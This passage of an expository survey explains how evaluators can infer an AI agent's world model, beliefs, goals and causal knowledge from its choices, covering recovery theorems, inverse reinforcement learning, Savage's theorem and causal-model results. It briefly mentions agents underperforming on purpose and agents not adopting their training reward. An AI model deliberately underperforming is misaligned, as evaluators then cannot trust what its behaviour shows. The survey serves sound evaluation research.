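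Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a theorem about memory that uses only ordinary actions. Their agent sees its current state but not which of several possible worlds it is in, and the world stays the same throughout an episode. For instance, a robot might have to learn from experience whether attempts to move right in today's corridor succeed nine times in ten or only three. If good behaviour takes the agent to the same state in two worlds but requires different actions there, a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between those worlds when it reaches that state.

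The size of the difference depends on how much value a mistake loses. Suppose the agent always reaches the critical state at step 10, a wrong choice there lowers the value of what follows by 0.3, and future rewards lose 1% of their value per step. If the agent is within 0.03 of the best possible value in both worlds, the probability distributions of its memory in the two worlds must differ by at least 0.78, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The theorem guarantees no difference where one action is good enough in both worlds.

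Yamin and colleagues stress that an agent can tell worlds apart without knowing how they work. A robot could remember only "good day" or "bad day" and act well without storing either probability. To decode transition probabilities from memory, they add goals whose values equal one-step predictions and assume that the memory is sufficient to estimate those values for every action. This is close to assuming that the memory contains the predictions. Decoding also requires access to the memory, so it isn't a behavioural test.

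### Starting again from the same history

The original bets relied on the robot's ability to return to cell 3 and try again. When states are hidden, the equivalent is to return to the same history, which is impossible in a single run because a history only gets longer. In 2026, Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, solved this by assuming that the environment can be reset. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of a world with hidden states.) They use the resets to reproduce the same history and repeatedly test what follows it. They conclude that an agent can be optimal across a wide enough range of goals only if it contains, at least implicitly, a model that predicts what it will observe.

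Resets would solve the problem of the coin in the closed box. If each reset closes the lid and tosses the coin again, the evaluator can offer bets on the number of heads in ten episodes. An agent that is optimal for r = 0.6 switches sides at a lower threshold than one that is optimal for r = 0.9. These bets therefore separate the two cases, which no even bet within a single episode could do.

An exact history can take a very long time to recur. If it contains ten readings that each had a probability of one half, it recurs in only one episode in 1,024, and each further reading of this kind doubles the wait. Goyal and Yadav therefore also accept histories that leave the agent with approximately the same belief about the hidden state. In the corridor, for example, all histories that end with a reading of 3 lead to the same belief. They show that this adds only a small, bounded error and exponentially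 reduces the number of samples needed.

Resets are natural in games and simulators, but harder elsewhere. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) studies computer-use agents that try to return a computer to an earlier state. It counts a reset as successful only if the hidden part of the state matches as well as the visible part, and it treats two states as equivalent only if they would respond identically to future actions. A web page can look the same as it did an hour ago even though the login has expired. An evaluator who checked only the screen would count this as a successful reset, and would then mix predictions for two different situations. Goyal and Yadav's tolerance for imperfect resets helps only if the error in the hidden part of the state is small.

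### How the three answers compare

| | Cifuentes | Nayebi, with lotteries | Goyal and Yadav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Hidden transition function | Probabilities of future observations | Predictive model of observations |
| Goals | Repeated attempts, described in hidden states | Single predictions compared with known odds | A sufficiently rich class of goals, with histories that recur across episodes |
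| What the evaluator needs | Names for the hidden states and the probabilities of opening moves | A report channel, and control over the actions that follow the report | Resets, at least approximate ones |
| Guarantee | Error of order 1/√m if regret never exceeds a limit below one half | Mean squared error of at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²) | Recovery from optimal agents, with a small added error for imperfect resets |

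For most evaluators, the predictive state is a more sensible target than the hidden transition probabilities, because it covers everything the agent could observe and an agent can learn it without privileged information. The hidden transition probabilities are worth recovering when the evaluator has independent access to the hidden state, as the designer of a simulator does, and wants to know whether the agent has learned them.

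Nayebi's lottery method makes the weakest assumptions about the environment. It does not require a return to an earlier state, repetition, or any particular structure in the hidden dynamics. It requires more of the agent's interface, and is better suited to a system that can answer questions than to one that can only move. For a system that answers questions, though, the method is close to asking for a forecast and checking it against events.

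None of the three results covers a household robot that pursues goals it can check for itself, does worse if it wastes time, cannot have its day restarted and has no way to report a bet. Cifuentes's argument fails because the robot's goals concern observations and it does worse if it wanders. Nayebi's result needs the agent to report bets, and Goyal and Yadav's procedure needs resets. Yamin and colleagues' first theorem could still show that such a robot must remember which kind of day it is having, provided that different days call for different actions at the same point. Cifuentes left open how much more an evaluator could recover from an agent's choices when its goals concern observations, and the robot's case adds the loss from wasted time.

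## Separating what an agent believes from what it wants

The robot believed p was 0.7 when it was 0.3, and its behaviour led the evaluator to record 0.65. That estimate is 0.35 away from the corridor's true value but only 0.05 away from the robot's belief. The recovery theorems concern the corridor's true value, and they don't apply to this robot because they assume a competent agent. To predict or correct a mistaken agent, an evaluator needs the agent's subjective model instead, and can infer it from the agent's choices only by knowing or assuming what the agent is trying to achieve.

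### Planning and its two inverses

Planning works out a policy from an environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal, usually expressed as a reward for each state and action, from a policy and an environment. Richens and colleagues present model recovery as the third of these problems, in which the environment is worked out from a policy and a goal.

Both inverse problems need variety in whatever the evaluator holds fixed. One optimal policy for one goal leaves many environments possible, which is why the recovery procedure uses many goals. Likewise, one optimal policy in one environment leaves many rewards possible. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a family of them. Take any function h that gives each state a number, and replace the reward r(s, a) with

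r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′)P(s′ | s, a) − h(s),

where β is the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the current one. Along any path, what the agent gains from h on arriving in a state it pays back on leaving, so the best policy stays the same. The cancellation depends on P, however. If the transition probabilities change, the two rewards can recommend different actions. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments fixes the reward up to a constant.

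That proof assumes the agent's beliefs are known. The problem is much worse when both the beliefs and the goal are unknown. The robot described earlier has a single try at the jump back to the middle, which works with probability 0.6 from the left end and 0.9 from the right. An onlooker sees the robot head left and considers two explanations.

| | Believed chance, left | Believed chance, right | Value of success, left | Value of success, right | Expected value, left | Expected value, right |
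|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken robot | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Robot that likes the left end | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The first robot mistakes each end of the corridor for the other and doesn't care which end it jumps from. The second is right about the corridor and prefers jumping from the left. The robots agree on the expected value of each jump, so they also make the same choice between either jump and a lottery ticket with a prize worth 1, whatever the odds on the ticket, and offering them more choices of this kind can't distinguish them.

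The two robots are still different. If both watch a thousand jumps from each end, the first will start going right and the second will keep going left. *Math for AI safety* gives a more dangerous example, a drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the delivery address. Correcting the map would fix that drone, but not one that wanted the pizza on the highway.

### Fixing one of the two

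Behaviour provides too few numbers to determine both what an agent believes and what it wants. If the corridor robot randomises and pursues a single reward, its policy consists of five numbers, the probabilities of going right from each cell. By Rawat and Rust's formula, the reward, the transition table and β together contain 56 unknowns, so recovering them requires information or assumptions from outside the data.

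Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the true probabilities. They can then estimate those probabilities from records and use people's choices only to infer the reward. Bellot and colleagues make a similar assumption about AI systems, called *grounding*, which says that the system's beliefs about the effect of each decision match the real effects in the environment where the evaluator has observed it. They suggest this might be reasonable if the system was trained by reinforcement learning in that environment. But anyone who assumes that the beliefs are accurate can't use the same choices to discover that one is false.

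Alternatively, researchers can assume the agent's goal and infer its beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe research on professional tennis players that infers what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. The researchers assume that a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and they restrict the form the beliefs can take. Assuming the goal seems safe enough for tennis, but it is less safe for a trained AI agent, even when its developers wrote down the reward. *Math for AI safety* notes that such agents often do not adopt the training reward as their goal, especially in environments unlike the training one.

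### Savage's theorem

A famous result seems to derive both beliefs and values from choices alone. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage considered a person who chooses between *acts*. An act is a function from *states*, the ways the world might be, to *consequences*, what the person ends up with (Denti, 2015, *Subjective Expected Utility*). Carrying an umbrella has the consequence "dry but encumbered" in every state, while leaving it at home leads to "soaked" in some states and "dry and unencumbered" in others.

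Savage's axioms require the person to rank all acts consistently. In comparing two acts, for instance, the person has to ignore any states in which both have the same consequence. If the ranking obeys all the axioms, then there is a probability P for the states and a utility u for the consequences such that the person prefers act f to act g exactly when

Σ P(s)u(f(s)) > Σ P(s)u(g(s)).

The theorem shows that, within this form, P is unique and u is unique apart from its zero point and unit. The probabilities come from comparing bets with the same prize. Someone who would rather win £10 if it rains than £10 if a coin lands heads must consider rain more likely than heads, and finer comparisons narrow the probability further, much as Nayebi's lotteries do.

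The method works only if £10 is worth the same to the person whether or not it rains. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *State-Dependent Utilities*, note that Savage's probability is unique only relative to a choice of what counts as a constant outcome, and that several choices are often reasonable.

For example, suppose the corridor robot doesn't know whether tomorrow's floor will be wet, and the evaluator offers it prizes of battery charge. One unit of charge takes the robot two metres on a dry floor but one metre on a wet floor. The robot is indifferent between receiving a unit if the floor is wet and receiving a unit if it is dry. If a unit of charge is worth the same to the robot in both cases, it must think wet and dry equally likely. But if a metre of travel is worth the same in both cases, the prize on the dry floor is worth twice as much, so the robot must think dry half as likely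 as wet, which makes its probability of a wet floor 2/3. As long as value is proportional to the amount of charge, both accounts predict every choice the robot will make between such prizes.

The same trick works for any distribution Q that rules out the same states as P. If we replace P with Q and multiply the value of everything in state s by P(s)/Q(s), the sums above do not change. The table of the two jumping robots is an example.

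Some philosophers doubt that Savage's probabilities are beliefs even when it is clear which outcomes are constant. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that theorems like Savage's cannot characterise degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grant that someone's actual beliefs might have little to do with those derived from their preferences, but suggest that the derived beliefs are the best explanation of those preferences. The position in *Realism and representations in decision theory* fits the robots better. It holds that theories with different probabilities and values can imply exactly the same preferences without being equivalent as accounts of an agent's psychology. So Savage's theorem supports the as-if claim, and only once someone has settled which outcomes are constant.

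### How much a hidden preference distorts recovery

The recovery theorem treats winning the bet as the constant outcome, so it assumes that the robot cares only about its chance of winning, not which side it wins on. Suppose instead that the robot values a win on the "more than k" side twice as much as a win on the other. With p = 0.3 and ten attempts, it now also opens left at threshold 3, because twice the 0.350 chance of winning on that side is more than the 0.650 chance of winning on the other. It switches at 4, and the estimate of p is 0.35 instead of 0.25.

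If the robot valued the outcome "move right from cell 3 and reach cell 4" at twice the prize in Nayebi's lotteries, it would prefer the outcome to every ticket with less than a 60% chance of winning, and the evaluator would record 0.6 instead of the true 0.3. Bets on many attempts reduce this distortion. A robot that values one side of such a bet v times as much as the other still gets at least 1/v of the best achievable chance of winning, so its preference acts like a regret of at most 1 − 1/v, and the theorem's error bound still applies. For v = 2 and 500 attempts, the estimate is within 0.03 of the truth.

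The protection disappears if the preference grows with the number of successes. If each success in the record doubles the value the robot places on winning, the robot bets as if p were 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or 0.46, and more attempts only bring the estimate closer to that wrong figure. The arithmetic is the same as for the icy slope, where the robot's difficulty in getting back changed the weight of each success. Here the corridor is ordinary, and the distortion comes from the robot's preference.

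### When the agent may also be irrational

So far, both explanations of why the robot heads left assume that it chooses sensibly given what it believes and wants. A third explanation is that it knows the corridor and wants only to make the jump, but plans badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows the true environment and the agent's complete policy, but nothing about how well the agent plans. The observer has to split the policy into a reward and a *planner*, which is whatever turns a reward into behaviour. The planner includes all of the agent's biases and false beliefs. Without further assumptions, any reward fits any policy, because the reward can be paired with a planner that ignores it and outputs the observed behaviour.

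The natural response is that such explanations are contrived and that a preference for simple ones will get rid of them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward, and find that the contrived explanations do very well. For the corridor robot, three of them would be:

- it values nothing, and follows a fixed list of moves;
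- it values, in each cell, exactly the move it makes there, and looks no further ahead;
- it hates exactly the moves it makes, and always picks what it hates most.

Each of these explanations takes hardly more code than the policy itself, and no explanation can take much less, since it has to generate the policy. An explanation of a person's behaviour that other people would accept is probably longer, because it needs extra information, such as how strongly each bias operates and in which situations.

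Armstrong and Mindermann say that this last step is a conjecture. The whole comparison also depends on the programming language, and they can only require that it be "reasonable". Their argument about reversal needs much weaker assumptions. If we negate the reward in any explanation and have the planner minimise where it used to maximise, the behaviour is identical and the program is only a few symbols longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell what someone wants from the exact opposite. More observation doesn't help either, because the observer already knows the whole policy.

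The recovery bets run into the same limit. When the threshold is ten, "at most ten successes in ten attempts" is certain and "more than ten" is impossible, whatever the robot believes about p. If the robot backs the impossible side, the evaluator learns that its choices don't serve the stated goal. But it may be trying to win and getting everything backwards, or it may be trying to lose and doing it well. (An agent that underperforms on purpose is an example of the latter.)

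People constantly judge what others want and where others have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will be enough to infer what an agent wants.

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) ask people to choose between short stretches of behaviour instead of watching those people act. In their example, someone wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, so they prefer a robot that steps left. A method that assumes the person's beliefs are correct infers that something valuable is at the left edge, and so mistakes a false belief for a goal.

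Marklund and Van Roy instead score each stretch by the rewards along the way plus the person's estimate, which may be wrong, of how things will go from its final state. The rewards can be separated from the estimate because stretches that end in the same state share the same estimate, so a choice between them depends only on the rewards. Their theorem assumes that the person's preferences over complete futures come from some reward, and that the person judges each stretch by imagining that the future follows one fixed policy and one fixed transition table. If both axioms hold, the fitted reward expresses the person's real preferences, even when the imagined future is nothing like the true one.

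This is a good answer to the claim that goals and false beliefs can't be separated at all, though it excludes the reversed and contrived planners by assumption. It recovers the goal but not the world model, because the person's estimate for a state combines what they think will happen with how much they would like it, and many transition tables could produce the same estimates.

### Recovering the agent's own model

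Richens and colleagues describe a change to their premise that makes the subjective model the target. In the variant, the agent's chance of reaching a goal and the best achievable chance both come from a model M that the agent holds, not from the true environment:

P_M(success under the agent's policy) ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest P_M(success) of any policy.

The agent may plan imperfectly, which is why δ can be above zero, but its choices must be ones that would be nearly optimal if M were true. The rest of the theorem is unchanged, including the procedure and its questions. The number returned is now within the same error bound of M's transition probability instead of the environment's, so the 0.65 from the mistaken robot is a good estimate of M's probability.

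The variant needs little data compared with Savage's theorem. Savage requires a ranking of all acts, including those the agent would never choose, while a policy shows only the agent's first choice. But the variant takes the goals as given and assumes the agent doesn't care how it achieves them. Its main limitation, which Richens and colleagues acknowledge, is that it assumes the agent has a world model and acts consistently with it. It can therefore show what is in the model but provides no evidence that there is one. The original theorem avoids this problem because it starts from the agent's success in the world.

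An evaluator can partly check the new premise by comparing different kinds of bet, which should agree if one model lies behind all the answers. Win rates can't be used for this check. For the mistaken robot, counting successes in ten attempts gives an estimated belief of 0.65 that the move will succeed. Asking it to choose between "exactly r successes" and "exactly r + 1" places that belief between 7/11 and 8/11, with a midpoint of 0.68. The bets are coarse enough that these estimates are compatible. If the second estimate had been 0.3, no single belief about the move could explain both.

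Agreement between estimates from different bets is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates can be wrong by similar amounts. The robot for which each success doubles the value of winning has an accurate belief of 0.3. Long bets on counts would put its belief at 0.46, and long bets on unbroken runs at 0.44. Without estimates precise enough to tell 0.46 from 0.44, an evaluator would conclude that the robot is consistently overconfident.

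The two premises are most useful together. If an agent does well in the true environment and is also consistent with its own model, the recovered number is close to both the true probability and the probability the agent believes, so those two must be close to each other. With 50 attempts, δ = 0.1 and a true probability of 0.3, the agent's belief can be wrong by at most about 0.14. When both premises hold, grounding therefore follows from the agent's performance, at least for the transitions the evaluator has tested.

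### Inferring mistaken beliefs from human play

Several years before the recovery theorems, *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) introduced a method for inferring people's mistaken beliefs about the effects of their actions. The method uses observations of a person performing tasks whose rewards are known. It assumes that the person chooses an action more often the better it looks under their own transition table, which describes what they believe each action will do. It then searches for the table that makes the observed actions most probable.

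One task is not enough. If the corridor robot has only ever tried to reach cell 5, a table in which every move leads straight to cell 5 makes all of its moves look excellent. Reddy and colleagues found two ways to reduce this problem. They use several tasks, since one table must then explain movement towards different targets, and they can restrict the table to next states that are reachable in reality. In simulations, where they knew the false beliefs because they had programmed them, both measures made the recovered beliefs more accurate. (The restriction helped when the false beliefs were not too far from the truth.)

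Reddy and colleagues then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The physics that best explained their play ran slower than the real game. The researchers used this to build an assistant that worked out where a player's input would have taken the craft under the imagined physics, then chose the real action that came closest to that outcome. With the assistant, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their average agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

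The improvement shows that the recovered physics was useful, but it is only indirect evidence that the players believed it. The assistant also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help anyone with ordinary reflexes. A player who understands the game perfectly but reacts late would probably look like one who thinks it runs slowly. Reddy and colleagues mention a related possibility, that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too demanding.

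Reddy and colleagues' method depends heavily on knowing the rewards. In a simulated grid world, they compared it with a variant of Herman, Gindele and colleagues' method from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016). The variant estimated the reward and the mistaken beliefs together. It beat random guessing but did much worse than the original method, which first learned the beliefs on tasks with known rewards. Reddy and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis to explain the gap.

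Where Reddy and colleagues had known rewards, later researchers have mostly added assumptions. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) again estimate the reward and the subjective dynamics together, for simulated robots with many moving parts. They note that without some constraint, a truly high reward can't be distinguished from a falsely optimistic model, since either makes an action attractive. Their constraint is a prior belief, of adjustable strength, that the expert's model predicts the recorded transitions well. Strengthening this prior made the learned policies more robust, and their algorithms outperformed earlier methods. But the prior doesn't suit an evaluator looking for errors in the expert's model, because a strong prior on accuracy explains those errors away.

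*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) instead assumes that the reward for a correct answer is known, and infers people's subjective probabilities from their choices between two answers. Its model can identify these beliefs only if the choices contain some noise. If people always picked the answer they thought more likely, their choices would show only which answer that was. When choices are noisy, how consistently someone picks one answer indicates how close the decision was. But the amount of noise is ambiguous, since a person may answer erratically out of confusion or because the reward is too small to matter.

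Other methods infer an agent's beliefs about the current state instead of the dynamics. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) considers every combination of goal and starting state and weights each by how well it predicts the agent's actions. It avoids the problem of false beliefs by assuming the agent knows the true state, so only the observer is uncertain. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, drop that assumption and have a household robot estimate what a human teammate believes about their surroundings. They tested this in a realistic simulation and on a physical robot, which used the estimate to decide when to offer help. A robot like this might work out that its teammate thinks the kitchen door is open, but not how often the teammate expects the door to stick.

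## Causal knowledge and predictions about new environments

A table of transition probabilities covers the effects of the robot's own moves, but has no entries for what happens when somebody else alters the corridor. An evaluator who has inferred an agent's beliefs often wants to predict how the agent will act after such a change.

Suppose the corridor floor is wet half the time, and a warning lamp is on nine times in ten when the floor is wet and one time in ten when it is dry. The robot again has a single try at the jump back to the middle. The jump works with probability 0.6 from the left end. From the right end, it works with probability 0.9 on a dry floor and 0.5 on a wet one. When the lamp is on, the floor is probably wet, so a jump from the right end succeeds with probability 0.54 and the robot should go to the left end. But if a technician has just switched the lamp on to test the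 bulb, the probability that the floor is wet is still 0.5. A jump from the right end then succeeds with probability 0.7, so the robot should go to the right end.

### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about cause and effect into three levels. *Association* concerns what one observation indicates about another, such as how likely the floor is to be wet when the lamp is on. *Intervention* concerns what happens if someone changes something, such as by switching the lamp on. *Counterfactuals* concern what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different, such as whether a robot that jumped from the right end and failed would have succeeded from the left. *Math for AI safety* uses smoke to illustrate the difference between association and intervention. Seeing smoke is a reason to expect fire, but making smoke with a smoke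 machine is not.

A *causal model* can be used to work out the effects of interventions. It is usually a graph with arrows from causes to their direct effects, plus a table of each variable's probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. To model an intervention, one replaces the table of the variable that someone has changed and keeps the others. In the corridor, the arrow runs from the floor to the lamp. When the technician overrides the lamp's table, the floor's table still gives 0.5.

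Suppose that in a different corridor the lamp comes on at random half the time, and its heat melts frost on the ceiling. The floor is wet 90% of the time when the lamp is on and 10% of the time when it is off. Here the arrow runs from the lamp to the floor, and switching the lamp on makes the floor wet with probability 0.9. In both corridors, the lamp is on and the floor wet 45% of the time, the lamp is off and the floor dry 45% of the time, and each of the other two combinations occurs 5% of the time. Because these frequencies are the same, nobody could tell the corridors apart by watching the lamp and the floor, however long they watched.

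### Agents that adapt to changes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) worked out what an agent must know to handle such changes. Their agent makes one decision, possibly after observing some of the variables, and receives a score that depends on its decision and the environment. Before deciding, it gets a description of any change someone has made. Regret here is the best achievable expected score minus the agent's expected score, not a fraction.

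If the agent decides optimally under every change in a large family, its decisions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the score, including those that matter only because they affect what the agent observes. If its regret is at most δ under every change, its decisions determine an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Weak causal links may be missing from this model. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any such change, even for a different score that depends on the same variables.

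One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and causes side effects, and the doctor can't experiment on the patients. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

The theorem also implies that no learning method can guarantee that a robot will choose correctly after the technician's test if its only data are records of the lamp and the floor. Both directions of the arrow fit those records, but they require opposite choices. The robot needs further data or an assumption that favours one direction.

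### Finding where the decision changes

The proof uses a switching point, as the corridor bets did, but the evaluator varies the environment instead of the goal. *Math for AI safety* explains this with an agent that chooses between two treatments. A hidden variable, 0 or 1, decides which treatment works, and the agent is scored on whether it cures the patient. The evaluator sets the variable to 1 with probability α, tells the agent the value of α, and raises α until the agent switches treatments.

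For example, suppose treatment A cures 80% of patients when the variable is 0 and none when it is 1. Treatment B cures none when it is 0 and an unknown share b when it is 1. The chance of a cure is 0.8(1 − α) with A and bα with B. If the agent switches from A to B at α = 2/3, the two chances must be equal there, so b = 0.4. An evaluator who knew neither cure rate would learn only that B's is half of A's.

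Richens and Everitt supply the missing yardstick by mixing the situation of interest with one where they have fixed every variable, so that they know what each decision would score. (Nayebi's lotteries, with their known odds, did the same job.) Let Δ be the unknown difference in expected score between two decisions in the situation of interest, and Δ′ the known difference in the fixed situation. If the agent changes its decision when the situation of interest has probability q, then

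qΔ + (1 − q)Δ′ = 0,

and the evaluator can solve for Δ.

In the corridor, this method can reveal the direction of the causal arrow between the lamp and the floor. The evaluator first covers the lamp, so the robot has to rely on the announcement. With probability q, the technician switches the lamp on and leaves the floor alone. Otherwise, the technician soaks the floor. The right end is the better choice when the probability that the floor is wet is below 0.75. A robot that knows the lamp has no effect on the floor puts this probability at 1 − q/2, so it changes from the left end to the right as q rises past 0.5. From that value of q, the evaluator can calculate that switching the lamp on leaves the floor wet with probability 0.5.

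A second test, with the lamp switched off, gives 0.5 again, so the lamp doesn't affect the floor. The evaluator then uncovers the lamp and soaks or dries the floor in various mixtures. The robot's switching points now show that the lamp comes on nine times in ten after a soaking and one time in ten after a drying, so the arrow must run from the floor to the lamp.

In larger environments, the evaluator starts with the variables that affect the score directly and works back through their causes one at a time. Changes in a single decision are enough to reconstruct relations among variables the agent may never observe. Richens and Everitt find this surprising, but it is less surprising given that the evaluator has to set every one of those variables at some point.

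### What the theorem assumes

The evaluator has to know the list of variables and the agent's score for every combination of decision and circumstances. In the lamp example, this includes the chance of a successful jump from each end on each kind of floor. Without knowing the score, the evaluator again can't separate the agent's beliefs from its goals.

The theorem also requires the agent to cope with every change that fixes a variable or remaps its values without reference to other variables, such as adding a constant or swapping yes and no. The agent must also cope with random mixtures of these changes and with the hiding of any of its observations. Richens and Everitt chose these changes because they are possible whatever the causal graph is. A change like "make the floor depend on the lamp" would be impossible if the lamp already depended on the floor, so using it would presuppose the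 graph that the evaluator wants to find. They expect an agent that handles fewer changes to reveal part of the graph, but they don't prove how much.

The theorem also requires that no single decision be best in all circumstances. Otherwise an agent could always make that decision without knowing anything about the environment. The theorem holds only for "almost all" environments, because an exact coincidence can make a variable irrelevant to every decision. For example, if a variable changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average, and the score depends only on the average, the variable won't affect any decision.

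The most restrictive assumption for an agent like the corridor robot is that its decision doesn't change anything in the environment that affects the score. Choosing which end to jump from doesn't change the lamp or the floor, but most robots act by changing their surroundings. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that the result holds without this assumption. The procedure in a workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), requires the evaluator to know in advance the probabilities of everything the decision directly affects, which in the corridor includes the cell that each move leads to. An evaluator using that version would therefore need the transition table before starting, and would learn only about the rest of the environment.

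The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that the agent is told of each change, while real agents have to detect changes with sensors that are themselves part of the world. Richens and Everitt had argued that being told can only make the task easier, so an agent that must find out for itself needs at least the same knowledge. This is a good defence of the theorem, but it doesn't show that many agents satisfy its premise. A robot that detects a wet floor with its camera can't keep its regret low in tests where the evaluator covers the camera, unless it can also be told that the floor is wet.

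### Why success at many goals shows less

In the corridor bets, the goal varied but the environment stayed the same. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be optimal for every such goal without knowing which of two variables that change together causes the other.

Suppose the robot's state includes the floor and the lamp as well as its cell, and the states of the floor and lamp are redrawn at every step. The transition table then gives a probability of 0.45 for "wet and on" at the next step, 0.05 for "wet and off", and so on. These numbers are the same whether the floor controls the lamp or the lamp controls the floor. The robot can pursue any goal as well as possible by planning with this table, so even perfect success at every goal does not show which one controls the other. A robot that has learned this table could still choose the wrong end after the technician's test.

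Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. The missing knowledge concerns changes that the agent cannot make. If the robot had a move that switched the lamp on, the table would have entries showing whether the floor got wet after that move. A shorter time step could also help, because if the lamp comes on a second after the water arrives, a table with one-second steps records the order.

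Nayebi states precisely what causal information a recovered table contains in two corollaries. In the first, the table approximates the effects of intervening with the agent's own actions, which puts it on the second of Pearl's levels. This requires that choosing an action amounts to an intervention, which can fail if an unrecorded factor influences both the choice and the result. Any mismatch between the two adds directly to the error bound.

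The second corollary is that even a perfect table generally doesn't determine counterfactuals. Suppose the robot tries to move right from cell 3 in the ordinary corridor and fails, and we want to know whether a left move would have worked at that moment. The table gives success probabilities of 0.9 for right moves and 0.6 for left moves, but it doesn't show how the two are related on a single occasion. If separate faults cause the failures, a left move would have worked with probability 0.6. If both moves fail when the same motor lacks power, and left moves need more power, it would have failed too. If right moves fail only when the floor tilts to the left, which helps left moves, it would have worked. All three corridors can have exactly the same table. The exception is a world without chance, where the table gives the only possible result of each action and so determines what any other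 action would have done.

### Two models of the same patients

An evaluator often has records of an agent in one environment and wants to predict its behaviour in another. Bellot and colleagues derive exact limits on such predictions under generous assumptions. They assume that the agent is grounded, so its beliefs are correct in the environment where the evaluator has observed it, and that it maximises a known score according to some causal model. They also assume that the evaluator knows how often each outcome follows each decision in that environment.

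In the medical example outlined earlier, an AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure also has two levels, 0 and 1. Patients are of five equally common types, but neither the AI nor the evaluator can see a patient's type. The AI must then treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at level 1. In the table, 1 means the patient recovers.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual result, treatments 0 / 1 | On second drug, model 1 | On second drug, model 2 |
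|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Recovery rate | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both models match every result in the original population, where treatment 1 is better. For patients on the second drug, treatment 1 is better under model 1, but treatment 0 is better under model 2. The models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1. Their predictions differ for the other three types because nobody has seen how those patients respond at level 1.

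In the example, model 1 is the true one. An AI with model 2 would have a flawless record in the original population, so we couldn't tell from that record that it would choose the worse treatment for the new patients. That treatment cures 20% of them, while the other cures 80%.

### When an observer can rule out a treatment

Sometimes the record does settle the matter. The drug changes nothing for patients whose blood pressure is already at level 1, so the results for them still hold. For everyone else, the AI could believe anything from no recoveries to full recovery. Each treatment therefore has a lowest and a highest recovery rate that the AI could expect from it:

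- the lowest is the share of all patients who were at level 1 and recovered;
- the highest is the same share plus the share of patients who were not at level 1.

Bellot and colleagues prove that, when the AI knows nothing else about the patient, an observer can rule out a treatment exactly when its highest rate is below the lowest rate of some alternative. In the example, the rate ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0 and from 0.4 to 1 for treatment 1. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. When the AI knows more about the patient, the formula is longer but uses the same comparison.

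Suppose instead that 80% of patients were already at level 1, and that among them treatment 0 cured 30% and treatment 1 cured 90%. The range is then 0.24 to 0.44 for treatment 0 and 0.72 to 0.92 for treatment 1. The AI will not choose treatment 0, whatever it believes about the remaining patients.

So when the treatments don't affect blood pressure, the observer can rule one out only if more than half of the original patients were already in the new condition. Otherwise, the unknown part of the population is at least as large as the known part. The method is therefore most useful when a change makes a common situation universal, and least useful when the new situation was rare or unprecedented, which is probably when an evaluator would most want a prediction.

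Records from several environments narrow the ranges. If the AI is also grounded among patients on the second drug, its decisions there are fully predictable, apart from ties. Vaguer information about the change widens the ranges. If the AI learns only that the causes of blood pressure have changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the records contain. In Bellot and colleagues' example of an older population, 90% of patients are at level 1, but even with that figure the observer can't rule out either treatment. The ranges also widen if the AI's beliefs are only roughly correct, or if it maximises something that is only correlated with recovery.

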